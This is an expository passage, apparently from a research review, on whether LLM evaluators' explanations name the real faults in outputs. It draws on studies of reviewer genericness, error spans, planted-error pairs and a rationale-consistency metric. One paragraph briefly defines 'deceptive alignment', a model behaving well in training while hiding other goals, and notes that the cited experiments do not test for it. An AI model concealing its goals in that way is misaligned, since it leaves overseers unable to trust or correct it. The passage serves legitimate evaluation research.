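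In the same paper, when 27 people solved visual puzzles, seeing an explanation after the AI's answer raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but left their accuracy about the same, so the pattern isn't general even there. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a larger mismatch. Explanations raised people's confidence in predicting GPT-4's answers from 3.21 to 4.38, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

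Zhang and colleagues measured both preference and benefit for the same explanations, and found that the explanations participants preferred were not always the ones that helped them most. One method gave the LLM that wrote the explanations a description of the agent's decision rules, and another gave it samples of the agent's behaviour. Participants predicted the agent's next move far better with the first method's explanations, yet showed no significant preference for them. They preferred a human expert's explanations to the first method's, although their predictions were about equally good with either.

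Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report a similar pattern among people judging a model's solutions to hard exam problems. Participants called explanations helpful most often when they argued only for the model's answer (83%, compared with 72% for explanations that argued both for and against it). But people accepted 58% of wrong answers with the one-sided explanations and 47% with the two-sided ones. Each figure comes from about 100 judgments, so chance could account for the difference, but nothing in the data suggests that the better-liked explanations protected people from mistakes.

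Earlier research had already found a gap between what makes a rationale look good and what makes it helpful. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had five people answer each question, read a model's rationale and answer again. By majority vote, a rationale counted as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, not useful if the answer was wrong afterwards, and unsure if the answer was right both times. Across three models, 18% of rationales were useful and 35% were not useful on one set of questions, compared with 15% and 55% on another.

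The low figures for usefulness partly reflect the definition, because a rationale can't correct an answer that was already right. Rationales fixed at least 34% of the questions that people initially got wrong in the first set, and at least 22% in the second. These percentages are the useful cases divided by the useful and not-useful cases together. They are minimums because the "not useful" group includes people whom the rationale misled as well as people who were wrong all along.

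Two common measures of a rationale's quality, the model's own accuracy and the rationale's similarity to a human-written one, had almost no relation to whether it helped people. One rationale that corrected people's answers was about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It gave the late 1600s as the start of the movement and 1888 as the year of Capone's birth. The first date is wrong by more than two centuries, but the rationale still supported the correct conclusion, that he could have.

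Joshi and colleagues didn't ask people which rationales they liked, so their results directly challenge other measures of quality, not preference. They used GPT-3 and smaller models, which make mistakes that current models rarely would. Rated quality can also differ from usefulness when the reader is a machine. Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, found that explanations with higher scores for validity and factual correctness were no more useful to a model classifying the answers. The lower-scoring explanations contained more invented material, some of which may have given the classifier helpful context.

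### Repairing the preference test

A defender of preference tests can reply, largely correctly, that most of these are faults of particular tests and that better raters, materials and questions would fix many of them.

The premise that readers recognise real errors is more plausible when the readers are experts. Hosking and his co-authors found factual errors that crowd workers had missed. But even experts may not check. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of LLM feedback on fiction, has a simple remedy. Annotators wrote their own feedback on the story before they saw the model's, which encouraged them to read the story carefully and gave them some idea of what a good critique should mention.

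A researcher can plant errors to measure checking and recognition instead of assuming them. For example, the researcher could change 1978 to 1987 in a summary, then show readers one explanation that names the wrong date and a smoother one that doesn't. The share of readers who choose the explanation that names the error is an estimate of the win rate in the formula above. This estimate could be too high, because planted errors may be easier to find than the errors models make on their own.

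Asking readers why they rejected an explanation can help show whether they reward correctness. Kim and colleagues asked, but didn't offer factual error as an option. *VIS-Shepherd* (2025), which trains a model to criticise charts, told raters beforehand to choose the critique that better identified serious defects, or that acknowledged when there were none. This instruction should shift choices towards correctness, but it can't help raters who miss a false statement, as Trivedi and colleagues' volunteers seem to have done.

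Separate scores for each attribute support the same premise, since a reader can mark an explanation as well written but wrong. *Help Me Write a Story* has separate questions about correctness, error detection and specificity. But readers' scores for one attribute tend to affect their scores for others. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers a response to the wrong request, the workers also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, though neither depends on the request. A reader who dislikes an explanation's tone may likewise give it a lower score for correctness.

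With all of these repairs in place, a preference test could be decent evidence that the winning explanation is the more correct one, but the preference itself would contribute little of that evidence. If experts have already established whether each explanation names the planted error, the researcher can count those that do and use preference votes for matters of taste, such as tone and readability.

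Repairs of this kind do not support the assumption that readers prefer the explanations that help them. An expert can choose an explanation because it is correct and still learn nothing from it. Only a test on an actual task can show whether an explanation helps.

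## What makes an explanation generic, and how common it is

In the Prometheus test, "too general" only meant more general than the feedback it was compared with. The substitution test gives the label a fixed meaning by counting how many other outputs the same explanation would fit.

### Counting the outputs that fit

Suppose a pool contains N outputs and an explanation fits k of them. Someone who sees only the explanation and has to guess which output it belongs to can narrow the field from N to k. The information gained, in bits, is

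log₂(N/k),

where each bit halves the field. In a pool of 100 outputs, praise that fits 80 carries log₂(100/80) = 0.32 bits, and a complaint that fits 2 carries log₂(100/2) = 5.6 bits. A sentence that fits all 100 carries none.

The formula is only an illustration, and its result depends on the pool. If 100 models summarise the same article, thirty might get the founding year wrong in the same way, and the complaint about 1987 would then score only 1.7 bits. The formula also doesn't measure correctness. The false complaint about the founder's name might fit two other summaries in the pool but not the one it was written about, and it would still score 5.6 bits. A whole explanation fits an output only if every sentence does, so a page of filler with one specific remark gets a high score. Scoring each sentence separately avoids this.

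Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, proposed a measure that does score each sentence, for peer reviews of papers on natural language processing (NLP). A machine-written peer review is a long evaluator's explanation, since the model reads a paper, scores it and sets out its strengths and weaknesses. Their measure, ITF-IDF, gives each sentence the value

log(n/O) · log(m/R)

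and averages over sentences and reviews. Here n is the number of sentences in the review, O is roughly how many of them resemble this one, m is the number of reviews in the pool, and R is roughly how many of those contain a similar sentence. The first factor penalises repetition within a review. The second is close to log₂(N/k), but R counts the reviews that contain such a sentence, whereas k counts the outputs it would fit. A complaint that would fit every paper therefore scores well if only one review happens to make it.

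Human reviews scored 6.04 on this measure, compared with 4.09 for Claude Opus, 3.82 for Gemini 1.5 and 3.34 for GPT-4. *TreeReview* (2025) applies the same formula to individual review comments. A variant in *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review* (2025) seems to compare each sentence with the other reviews of the same paper. That would be a poor test of genericness, because two reviewers who found the same real fault would lower each other's scores.

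Other measures look for surface signs of specificity. *ActReview* (2026) combines references to places in the paper, technical terms and quantities. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) counts references to figures, sections, equations and similar elements. Such counts are easy to compute, but a generic comment like "Figure 3 is clear", which could apply to many papers, also raises them. The counts in *PRAIB* correlated only modestly (0.39 for machine reviews, 0.30 for human ones) with ratings from a model trained on human annotations.

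Researchers can also test whether feedback is generic by swapping it between papers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled LLM feedback among papers from the same journal and category, then checked how much it still overlapped with the human reviewers' comments. Purely generic feedback would overlap just as much after the shuffle. The thesis concludes that the feedback was not merely generic. However, the test rules out only entirely generic feedback, because a review with one specific comment and nine generic ones would also lose overlap.

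### Brief, abstract and hedged explanations

A short explanation can be specific. "1987 should be 1978" is four words long and passes the substitution test. A long explanation can still be generic. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, review 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Five of the reviews degenerated into strings of short compliments, and one ended with 64 such sentences in a row, including "The study has been well-designed and well-executed."

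An abstract explanation leaves out detail but may still be checkable. "One of the dates is wrong" doesn't name the date, but a reader with the article can confirm it, and it fits only summaries with a wrong date. *Granuscore* (2026) measures how abstract a text is by its position in a hierarchy of word meanings, with higher scores for more abstract text. In the reviews that Fichtl and colleagues studied from ICLR, a machine learning conference, Llama scored 70.1 and Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, scored 70.0. Human reviews scored 68.4 and GPT-5's scored 60.7. Llama used far more stock criticism than Qwen despite their similar scores, so equally abstract reviews can differ in how generic they are. Nobody has compared Granuscore directly with people's judgments of granularity, so small differences in it may not mean much.

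Hedging expresses uncertainty about a claim but doesn't necessarily make it vaguer. A hedged explanation can be specific, as in "The founding year may be wrong, since the article seems to give 1978", and a confident one can be generic, as in "This is an outstanding summary". Hedges are harmful when they leave nothing to check, as in "The summary could perhaps benefit from more precision in places", which no summary could disprove.

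### Two hard cases

The first is accurate praise of an output with no errors. If 80 of 100 summaries have no errors, "The summary is accurate and complete" is true of all 80 and carries 0.32 bits of information. The comment is generic, but that is a weak criticism because it is correct and there were no errors for it to mention.

An evaluator could do better by listing what it checked, for example that the year, the founder's name and the sales figures all match the article. A human rater could then verify the list. But details can make praise look more specific than it is. Du and colleagues found that 53.2% of the sentences in the strengths sections of LLM reviews only rephrased the submission. Such a sentence passes the substitution test because it fits only one paper, but it adds no judgment to the authors' own claims. A stricter test would remove the topic words first. "The account of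 the firm's founding is clear and well organised" would become "The account is clear and well organised", which would fit most of the pool.

The second case is a detailed paragraph that only restates the rubric: "A score of 2 is for summaries with factual errors that could mislead a reader on an important point, and this summary falls into that category." If 10 of the 100 summaries got a 2, this explanation fits all 10 and carries 3.3 bits, but the reader already had those bits from the score. To measure what an explanation adds, the pool should contain only outputs with the same verdict. In that pool, the restated rubric fits all 10 summaries and adds nothing, while the complaint about 1987 adds 3.3 bits if it fits only one of them.

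Qwen's ICLR reviews contain a real example of generic explanations. The review form asks whether a paper needs an ethics review and accepts "No ethics review needed" as an answer. Qwen's median answer was 1,089 characters. Fichtl and colleagues say these answers restated the conference's ethics policy and explained why no review was necessary. Llama's median was 23 characters, about the length of the permitted answer.

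### Stock phrases in machine reviews

The same study has the clearest counts of generic criticism. It used 50 ICLR 2026 submissions, in the versions that the human reviewers had seen, and had three models review each one. It then searched the weaknesses and suggestions for phrases that would suit almost any machine learning paper, such as requests for "more detailed analysis", tests of "hyperparameter sensitivity" or "real-world datasets". It also searched for stock praise, such as "significant contribution", and counted references to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations.

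| | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-VL | GPT-5 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 50 | 50 | 50 | 192 |
| Mean length in words | 1,893 | 2,579 | 3,447 | 454 |
| Reviews with a given stock criticism | 9–37 (18–74%) | 2–24 (4–48%) | 0–8 (0–16%) | 14 at most (7%) |
| Reviews with any stock praise | 47 (94%) | 21 (42%) | 16 (32%) | 44 (23%) |
| References per review | 0.4 | 28.4 | 113.0 | 1.3 |

Longer reviews have more room for stock phrases. Llama's reviews were about four times as long as the human ones, but its most common stock criticism was ten times as frequent, so length can't fully explain the difference. Qwen's reviews were nearly six times as long and its most common phrase was six to seven times as frequent, which length could largely explain. GPT-5's reviews were more than seven times as long, but its most common phrase was only about twice as frequent, so it probably used less stock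 criticism per word than the human reviewers.

The models did this even though they were instructed not to use boilerplate and to keep only their least generic points. But a phrase search measures genericness only roughly. It can count a valid, specific criticism as generic, for example when a paper really lacks a test of hyperparameter sensitivity and the reviewer goes on to name the parameter that matters. It also misses generic complaints that are worded unusually. The analysis appears under a heading about Llama, so the phrases may be ones that Llama uses especially often.

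An overall quality score would not have shown most of this. GPT-5 rated each review from 1 to 7, using a rubric that lists a review "applicable to any paper" as an example of the lowest score. Llama's ICLR reviews averaged 3.5, the same as the human reviews.

Reference counts vary with the prompt as well as the model. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki and colleagues generated 11,000 reviews of 1,000 conference papers and found 2.47 references per review for GPT-5, 4.96 for a small Qwen model, 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for Google's Gemma 3, compared with 2.26 for people. Per 1,000 words, GPT-5 made 1.7 references and people made 4.2. Fichtl and colleagues found 113 references per review with the same version of GPT-5, but their prompt told it to cite section titles and the numbers of figures and tables. The two studies count references somewhat differently, though hardly enough to explain the gap.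 A developer therefore can't assume that a model's rate of specificity with one prompt will hold with another.

### Repeated criticisms and an audit of judges

Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, asked Google's Gemini Pro to criticise 246 published articles on information systems. Five runs per article, with three criticisms each, gave 3,690 criticisms, most with a short heading followed by details. Of the 2,376 different headings, 2,089 occurred once and 287 more than once, so 1,601 criticisms (43%) shared their exact heading with at least one other.

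After grouping similar headings, the researchers counted 181 criticisms about a lack of empirical evidence, 99 about limited generalizability and 78 about limited scope. The 25 largest groups contain 917 criticisms, a quarter of the total. Some of the repetition is harmless, because Gemini could raise the same valid point about one article in several runs. A common heading can also introduce a specific criticism. Under "Lack of Theoretical Grounding", one criticism names the theory that the article mentions but doesn't develop. Its next sentence recommends a more robust theoretical framework, advice that could appear in a review of almost any article. It isn't possible to tell from the headings alone how often the details were specific.

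*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports much more favourable results. The LLM judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on short outputs, such as whether a chatbot's answer encouraged harm, and explained each verdict in at most 50 words. Biskupski and Kleber inspected a subset of the explanations from three models and rated up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and from QwQ, an open reasoning model, as high quality. For the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, the share was 80% to 86%, depending on the prompt. Its common faults were explanations that didn't match the verdict or were too general.

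At most 14% to 20% of Qwen2.5 7B's explanations can therefore be too general, and the share is probably lower, since the paper counts this fault together with another. The paper also doesn't report how many explanations were read or what standard a high-quality one had to meet, and it recommends objective measures for future work. Its example of both faults doesn't illustrate excessive generality well. A chatbot had refused to explain how to steal art. The judge correctly found the answer harmless but added that it didn't entirely avoid explaining how to identify valuable works. The refusal contained no such information, so the explanation is better described as false than as general.

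The audit and the phrase counts can both be right because they cover different tasks. A harmful answer usually has one obvious feature to mention, and the prompt told the judges to mention the parts of the answer that mattered. A reviewer of a long research paper has to find something to criticise and can always make a generic complaint.

### The base-rate problem

In the study by Du and colleagues, LLMs praised the writing of all 20 papers they reviewed. For three of those papers, the human reviewers and the senior reviewer who weighed their reports agreed that the writing was unclear. An evaluator that praised every paper would be correct for up to 17 of the 20 without reading any. Stock praise also appeared in 30 of Llama's 31 reviews for *Nature Communications*, but the journal later published all 31 papers, so much of that praise may have been deserved.

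The share of generic explanations is hard to interpret when most outputs are good. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are good. A careful evaluator writes general praise for those 90 and names the fault in each of the other 10, while a careless one writes general praise for all 100. Their rates of generic explanation are 90% and 100%, and a sample of 30 explanations might not distinguish them. On the 10 faulty outputs alone, the rates are 0% and 100%.

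A general criticism such as "limited generalizability" applies to most studies, so it will often be true, but it is less likely to be a fair complaint about a strong paper. This may be why experts in the same study marked 17.7% of the sentences in LLM reviews of accepted papers as deficient, compared with 10.1% for rejected papers. Human reviews showed the opposite pattern. The explanation suggested in the study is that the models made superficial criticisms of good and bad papers alike, and that more of these were wrong when the paper was good.

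Researchers should therefore measure vagueness on outputs with a known fault, where general praise can't be an adequate explanation. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues did this with pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. Each judge chose the better answer and gave a short rationale. When the judge chose correctly, another model checked whether the rationale did more than restate the verdict. On a set of difficult pairs, the share of rationales that passed was 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 85.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 66.7% for GPT-4o and 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

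Those percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, and the one for Haiku from 75% to 100%. Judging by the figures and their intervals, the samples were very small, with 4 passes out of 9 for Flash and 11 out of 12 for Haiku. The checking model was also too strict with some rationales about omissions, so the true pass rates may be higher. The results suggest that a judge can choose correctly and still fail to explain what was wrong, but they can't establish how often any one model does so. The leading models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's low rate of stock criticism is some reason to expect current models to be less generic. A test of current models should also include faultless outputs, because an evaluator that invents a precise fault for every output would seem specific if tested only on faulty ones.

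## When explanations identify the real error

An explanation can be specific to one output and still name the wrong error. To check whether it names the real one, researchers need to know what is wrong with the output. Some have had experts read each explanation alongside the output. Others have planted the errors themselves, or collected experts' reasons in advance and looked for them in the evaluator's explanation.

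### Marking the faulty text

An error span is the stretch of text that an evaluator marks as faulty. Asking for one should prevent explanations that mention "minor inaccuracies" without locating them. In *TIGERScore*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's Llama 2 to mark error spans, using about 42,000 error analyses written by GPT-4. For each error, TIGERScore gives a location, a type of fault, an explanation with a suggested correction, and a penalty between −5 and −0.5. A text's score is the sum of its penalties, so a text with no reported errors scores 0.

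Human experts assessed 50 analyses from each of seven datasets. They objected to the explanations of 164 of the 459 listed errors and found the other 64.3% reasonable. They also rated each analysis from 1 to 5, and 70.8% got a 3 or higher. The 64.3% is a share of individual errors, although Jiang and colleagues describe both figures as shares of analyses. The 70.8% counts a 3, the middle of the scale, as a positive rating, and only 51% of the analyses got a 4 or a 5.

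An analysis could also get a good rating without explaining anything. In the 50 analyses of general instruction-following, TIGERScore listed only 14 errors, and the experts objected to 9 of the 14 explanations. Yet 27 of the 50 analyses got full marks, more than for any other task. Presumably most of the 27 correctly reported no errors.

TIGERScore also sometimes reported errors that did not exist. Jiang and colleagues ran it on the reference answers, which should have lost no points. The larger version deducted points from 75% of the reference solutions to grade-school maths problems, but from only 6% of the reference answers to questions that call for a long reply.

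GPT-4 checked 20 analyses per task and judged 89% free of invented or factually wrong content. The experts were much less lenient, even though they judged single errors, which have fewer chances to contain a mistake than a whole analysis does. Part of the difference may be because the experts also looked for faulty logic.

### Forty basketball reports

*OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) compared TIGERScore with two new evaluators. One is an ensemble in which five open models each list the errors in a text and a sixth model merges the lists. The other is a single small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on the ensemble's output. Five experts assessed what the three systems wrote about 40 basketball reports generated from tables of statistics, a task none of the systems had trained on.

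The experts labelled whether each span contained an error. They labelled each explanation as correct, partially correct, incomplete, vague, incorrect or not describing an error.

| | Ensemble | Small evaluator | TIGERScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reported | 366 | 308 | 65 |
| Span contains an error | 303 (83%) | 221 (72%) | 21 (32%) |
| Span contains no error | 47 | 56 | 2 |
| Span made up | 2 | 10 | 0 |
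| No span given | 14 | 21 | 42 |
| Explanation correct | 230 (63%) | 119 (39%) | 25 (38%) |
| Explanation partially correct | 42 | 63 | 7 |
| Explanation incomplete | 21 | 9 | 4 |
| Explanation vague | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| Explanation incorrect | 56 | 96 | 23 |
| Explanation describes no error | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Right span and correct explanation | 218 | 108 | 8 |

Kartáč and colleagues claim in their abstract that their explanations are "more than twice as accurate" as those of earlier systems. The ensemble's spans were, but its explanations were only 1.6 times as accurate as TIGERScore's, and the small evaluator's explanations were no better than TIGERScore's. TIGERScore did poorly on spans mostly because it left out locations. Of the 23 spans it gave, 21 were right.

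The systems differ more in how much they found. For the same 40 reports, the ensemble wrote 230 correct explanations and TIGERScore wrote 25. Nobody listed all the errors in the reports, so the number each system missed is unknown.

TIGERScore did worse here than in its developers' study, where experts found 64.3% of its explanations reasonable. The task seems to be the main reason, because the share was only 48% on the developers' table-to-text data, close to the 49% of its basketball explanations that were at least partially correct.

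Vague explanations were rare in all three systems, at 2% to 5% of the total, while incorrect ones made up 15% to 35%. This is nearly the opposite of the stock criticism in Llama's paper reviews, and the request for a span probably explains much of the difference. Across the three systems, 14 of the 77 explanations without a span were vague (18%), compared with 7 of the 545 with a correct span (1%). Some faults affect a whole text, so a missing span may sometimes reflect that kind of fault rather than cause the vagueness. Still, a span seems to make an explanation much more specific without making it correct.

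### Why explaining is harder than finding

Suppose a basketball report credits a player with 12 rebounds, while the table gives 9. To get the span right, an evaluator only has to mark "12 rebounds". To explain the error correctly, it must also find the right row and column and report that the figure is 9. An evaluator that misreads the figure as 7 can therefore mark the right span and still explain the error incorrectly.

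The experts found 20 correctly marked spans with incorrect explanations in the ensemble's output and 41 in the small evaluator's. Luck can play a part, because the reports contain so many errors that a marked figure has a good chance of being wrong whatever the evaluator's reason for marking it. The ensemble alone correctly marked more than seven spans per report.

Model size also seems to matter more for explaining an error than for locating it. The small evaluator's share of correct spans was 11 percentage points lower than the ensemble's. When the span was correct, the ensemble's explanation was also correct 72% of the time, compared with 49% for the small evaluator. A wrong explanation beside a correct span does less harm to a human rater, who still knows where to check, than to a revising model that copies a false figure from the explanation.

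When models aren't asked to look for errors, noticing an error can be harder than locating it. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice, unprompted, that a recommendation task rests on a flawed premise. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, noticed the flaw 52% of the time on average, and the best model did so 60% of the time. Models that noticed the flaw could usually locate it. OpeNLGauge prompts its models to look for errors, which makes detection easier but encourages false alarms, such as the 47 spans that the ensemble flagged but that contained no error.

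### Planted errors

A researcher who plants an error knows in advance what a correct explanation has to mention. The 2,092 pairs of answers in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* cover medicine, law, science, maths, logic and general knowledge. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write the faulty answer in each pair, with a single error of one of four types:

- **Fabrication:** the answer contains a plausible claim with no basis, such as an invented statistic.
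- **Logical reversal:** the answer turns one relationship around, such as cause and effect.
- **Overclaiming:** the answer makes a qualified statement absolute.
- **Omission:** the answer lacks a condition that it needs, such as a medical contraindication.

When one of the seven judges chose correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the judge's explanation. Claude's prompt included the correct answer and the type of planted error. The rule for these pairs was stricter than the paper's general definition, which also accepts a criterion of comparison. An explanation passed only if it pointed out the planted error. It failed if it only called one answer better or more accurate, or if it named a different error. Failing an explanation for naming a different error can be unfair, because GPT-4o may have made a second, accidental mistake that the judge was right to mention.

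Of 700 sampled explanations for correct choices, 622 (89%) passed. The low pass rates come from the difficult pairs, on which at least one of the seven judges chose wrongly. On these pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate was 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 83.3%, but the samples are so small that even this gap could be due to chance.

A pass rate among right verdicts can also flatter a judge that is rarely right. GPT-4o-mini's explanations passed in 75.0% of cases, not far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 85.7%. Li and colleagues therefore also calculate how often a judge gets both the verdict and the explanation right:

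P(right verdict and right error) = P(right verdict) · P(right error | right verdict).

On the difficult pairs, Sonnet chose correctly 89.7% of the time, so its combined rate is 0.897 × 0.857 = 76.9%. GPT-4o-mini's combined rate is 20.3%, which implies that it chose correctly only 27.1% of the time.

Small samples affect this comparison less. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate is probably based on four explanations, and its interval runs from 25% to 100%. Even if every explanation had passed, its combined rate could not exceed its accuracy of 27.1%. Sonnet's combined rate would still be 51% if its pass rate were 57%, the bottom of its interval. Using difficult pairs exaggerates the contrast, because a pair counts as difficult if GPT-4o-mini got it wrong. GPT-4o-mini is right much more often on ordinary pairs.

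### Checking the checker

One person reviewed 120 of Sonnet 4.6's decisions about explanations, including all 78 rejections in the sample of 700, and agreed with 110. The reviewer could see each decision, which makes agreement more likely. In all ten disagreements, Sonnet 4.6 had rejected an explanation that the reviewer would have accepted. Counting those ten as passes raises the pass rate for the whole sample from 88.9% to 90.3%.

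The person reviewed 42 passes and found no wrongly accepted explanation. That is reassuring, but with so few cases, the true share of wrong passes could be as high as 7%. That figure does not account for the influence of seeing the model's decisions.

Sonnet 4.6 also had an easier job than most automatic checkers, because the researchers had told it which answer was correct and what type of error to expect. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges rated other models' explanations of why a request had failed, but had no answer key. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for whether the reasons were correct. These ratings barely separated explanations that would have led to a successful request from those that wouldn't. A randomly chosen explanation of the first kind outranked one of the second kind 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared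 with 50% by chance. Some of the high ratings were probably fair, since the refusals had several grounds and an explanation could state one correctly and omit the rest.

The judges did much better when asked the more concrete question of whether acting on the explanation would work. GPT-6 Luna ranked the good explanation higher 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time. A developer who wants a model to check explanations should therefore ask it about a specific consequence, and first test it on cases with known answers.

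### Recovering the experts' reasons

Real outputs contain faults that nobody planted, often several at once. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares evaluators' reasons with those of human experts on 1,000 pairs of responses. The pairs come from HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences with written comments. GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into single points, dropped vague remarks, merged duplicates and kept only points about problems. Each pair has three to seven points, 4.4 on average.

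The evaluator lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another model, Qwen3 Plus, compares the reasons with the experts' points. Let H be the set of expert points for a pair, and let s(h, a) be a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the evaluator's reason a covers the expert point h. A vague reason scores 0. A matching π links each point to at most one reason and each reason to at most one point. The evaluator's result for the pair is the best total that any matching gives, divided by the number of expert points:

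max over π of Σ s(h, a) / |H|.

Rationale consistency is the average of this result over all pairs. The one-to-one rule prevents a broad reason such as "Response A ignores the instructions" from getting credit for every instruction that Response A broke.

The best of 19 recent models scored about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Models with similar outcome accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the experts' choice, could differ widely on this measure. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini had similar outcome accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro on outcome accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency.

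*RightDiff* (2026), a later paper with the same kind of data, reports a similar figure. A prompted model with no special training picked the experts' preferred response 68.2% of the time and recovered 42.1% of their core evidence.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to hide different goals. These experiments don't test for hidden goals, and a model that picked the right response for its tidier layout would get the same scores.

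### An advertisement for Tips

One of the paper's examples compares o3-mini with o3. A user asks for powerful advertisements for something called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three labelled options with emojis, under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The experts preferred B, and their comments yielded four points:

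1. A never mentions the name Tips, while B does.
2. A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
3. A exceeds 100 characters, counting the hashtags, and B does not.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Both models chose B. The paper prints three of o3-mini's reasons: B labels its slogans as under 100 characters while A doesn't mention the limit, B's emojis make it more appealing, and A doesn't separate its versions clearly. None of these matches an expert point, so o3-mini scores 0 out of 4. Its first reason comes close to the expert point about length but relies on B's heading instead of a count, so it would have sounded just as good if B's slogans had been too long.

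According to o3, only A breaks the limit, A never names the product, and B omits the wording about playing in advance but meets the other requirements better. The only error o3 missed was the hashtags, so it scores 3 out of 4. The two models did equally well on this item by outcome accuracy.

The explanation from o3-mini is specific, since a reader can check the heading, the emojis and the labels. Its statements about B's labels and heading are also true. It is weak by the definition of a correct explanation used here because these features matter little to the choice.

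### Valid reasons that earn nothing

Rationale consistency gives an evaluator no credit for noticing a real fault that the experts missed, and that fault takes up one of the evaluator's five places. The experts' points can also be debatable. In the example, three of Response A's four slogans are too long only because of their hashtags, and without them all four are under 100 characters. An evaluator that didn't count hashtags would lose credit for the point about length, even though its reading of the request is defensible.

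Processing the comments can also remove valid remarks. In another example, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher hypnotized him. One expert noted that the minister's first name was Douglas. Neither response had mentioned Douglas Hurd, but GPT-5 discarded the remark because it wasn't a criticism of either response. Leaving it out is reasonable when the task is to explain a preference, since both responses share the fault. But a developer who wanted to know what was wrong with the responses would have found the remark useful.

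The limit of five reasons also lowers the highest possible score. If the experts made seven points, an evaluator can recover at most five, or 71%. Most pairs have fewer points, so the limit accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.4 and 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the metric's reliability. They inspected 93 of the split comments and found them faithful to the originals. When they replaced Qwen3 Plus with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, the scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). They built a second set of 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators, and the models ranked in much the same order on it (rank correlation of 0.85).

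These checks support the ranking of models more than their absolute scores. Two models used for matching can agree closely and still make the same mistakes. More importantly, the paper doesn't report how many of one expert's points another expert would recover. If two experts recovered only half of each other's points, a score of 0.4 would be close to human performance. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is easier to interpret because the same expert points and the same five places applied to both.

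### What helps an evaluator name the error

Some types of error are easier to name than others. Li and colleagues' human check covered all 78 rejected explanations and 42 accepted ones, spread roughly evenly over the four types of error, so the number of failures of each type can be estimated. After correction for Sonnet 4.6's ten mistakes, omissions and overclaiming account for about 25 failures each, logical reversals for about 12 and fabrications for only 6 or 7. An evaluator can quote an invented statistic from the text, but identifying a missing contraindication requires knowing that the answer needed one. Error spans are also a poor format for omissions, because there is no text to mark.

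Omissions are also an exception to the rule that stronger evaluators do better. Li and colleagues made 139 pairs harder by adding a small flaw to the correct answer and some true statements to the faulty one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate judge overall, chose correctly in 81% of the pairs with a fabrication but in only 37% of those with an omission. The less accurate Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini reached 57% and 52% on omissions. There were only 30 omission pairs, so those two may have done little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Sonnet's 37% could also be due to chance, but the extra true statements may have made the faulty answer look more complete, and a judge that prefers the faulty answer is unlikely to name its fault.

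In the TIGERScore study, the share of explanations that experts accepted also varied by task. They accepted 67% to 70% for summaries, translations, long answers and stories, compared with 60% for maths and 48% for text generated from tables. They accepted 36% for instruction-following, but that figure is based on only 14 errors.

Finding every error is hard in long texts that contain many. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DEE*, trained a Llama 2 evaluator on outputs from four Alipay services and had experts compare its reports with a list of the known errors. The reports included every listed error in 83.2% of cases and no false ones in 89.1%. Coverage was lowest for stories, which tended to contain more errors. The share of texts in which an evaluator catches every error falls quickly as the number of errors per text grows. An evaluator that catches each error 95% of the time, independently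 of the others, will catch all five errors in a text only 77% of the time.

DEE also covered fewer of the errors in its reliability category, which includes invented facts. This seems to conflict with the good results for fabrications in Li and colleagues' pairs, probably because their judges were given a correct answer beside the faulty one, which made the invented claim a visible difference, while DEE was given only the user's input and the output.

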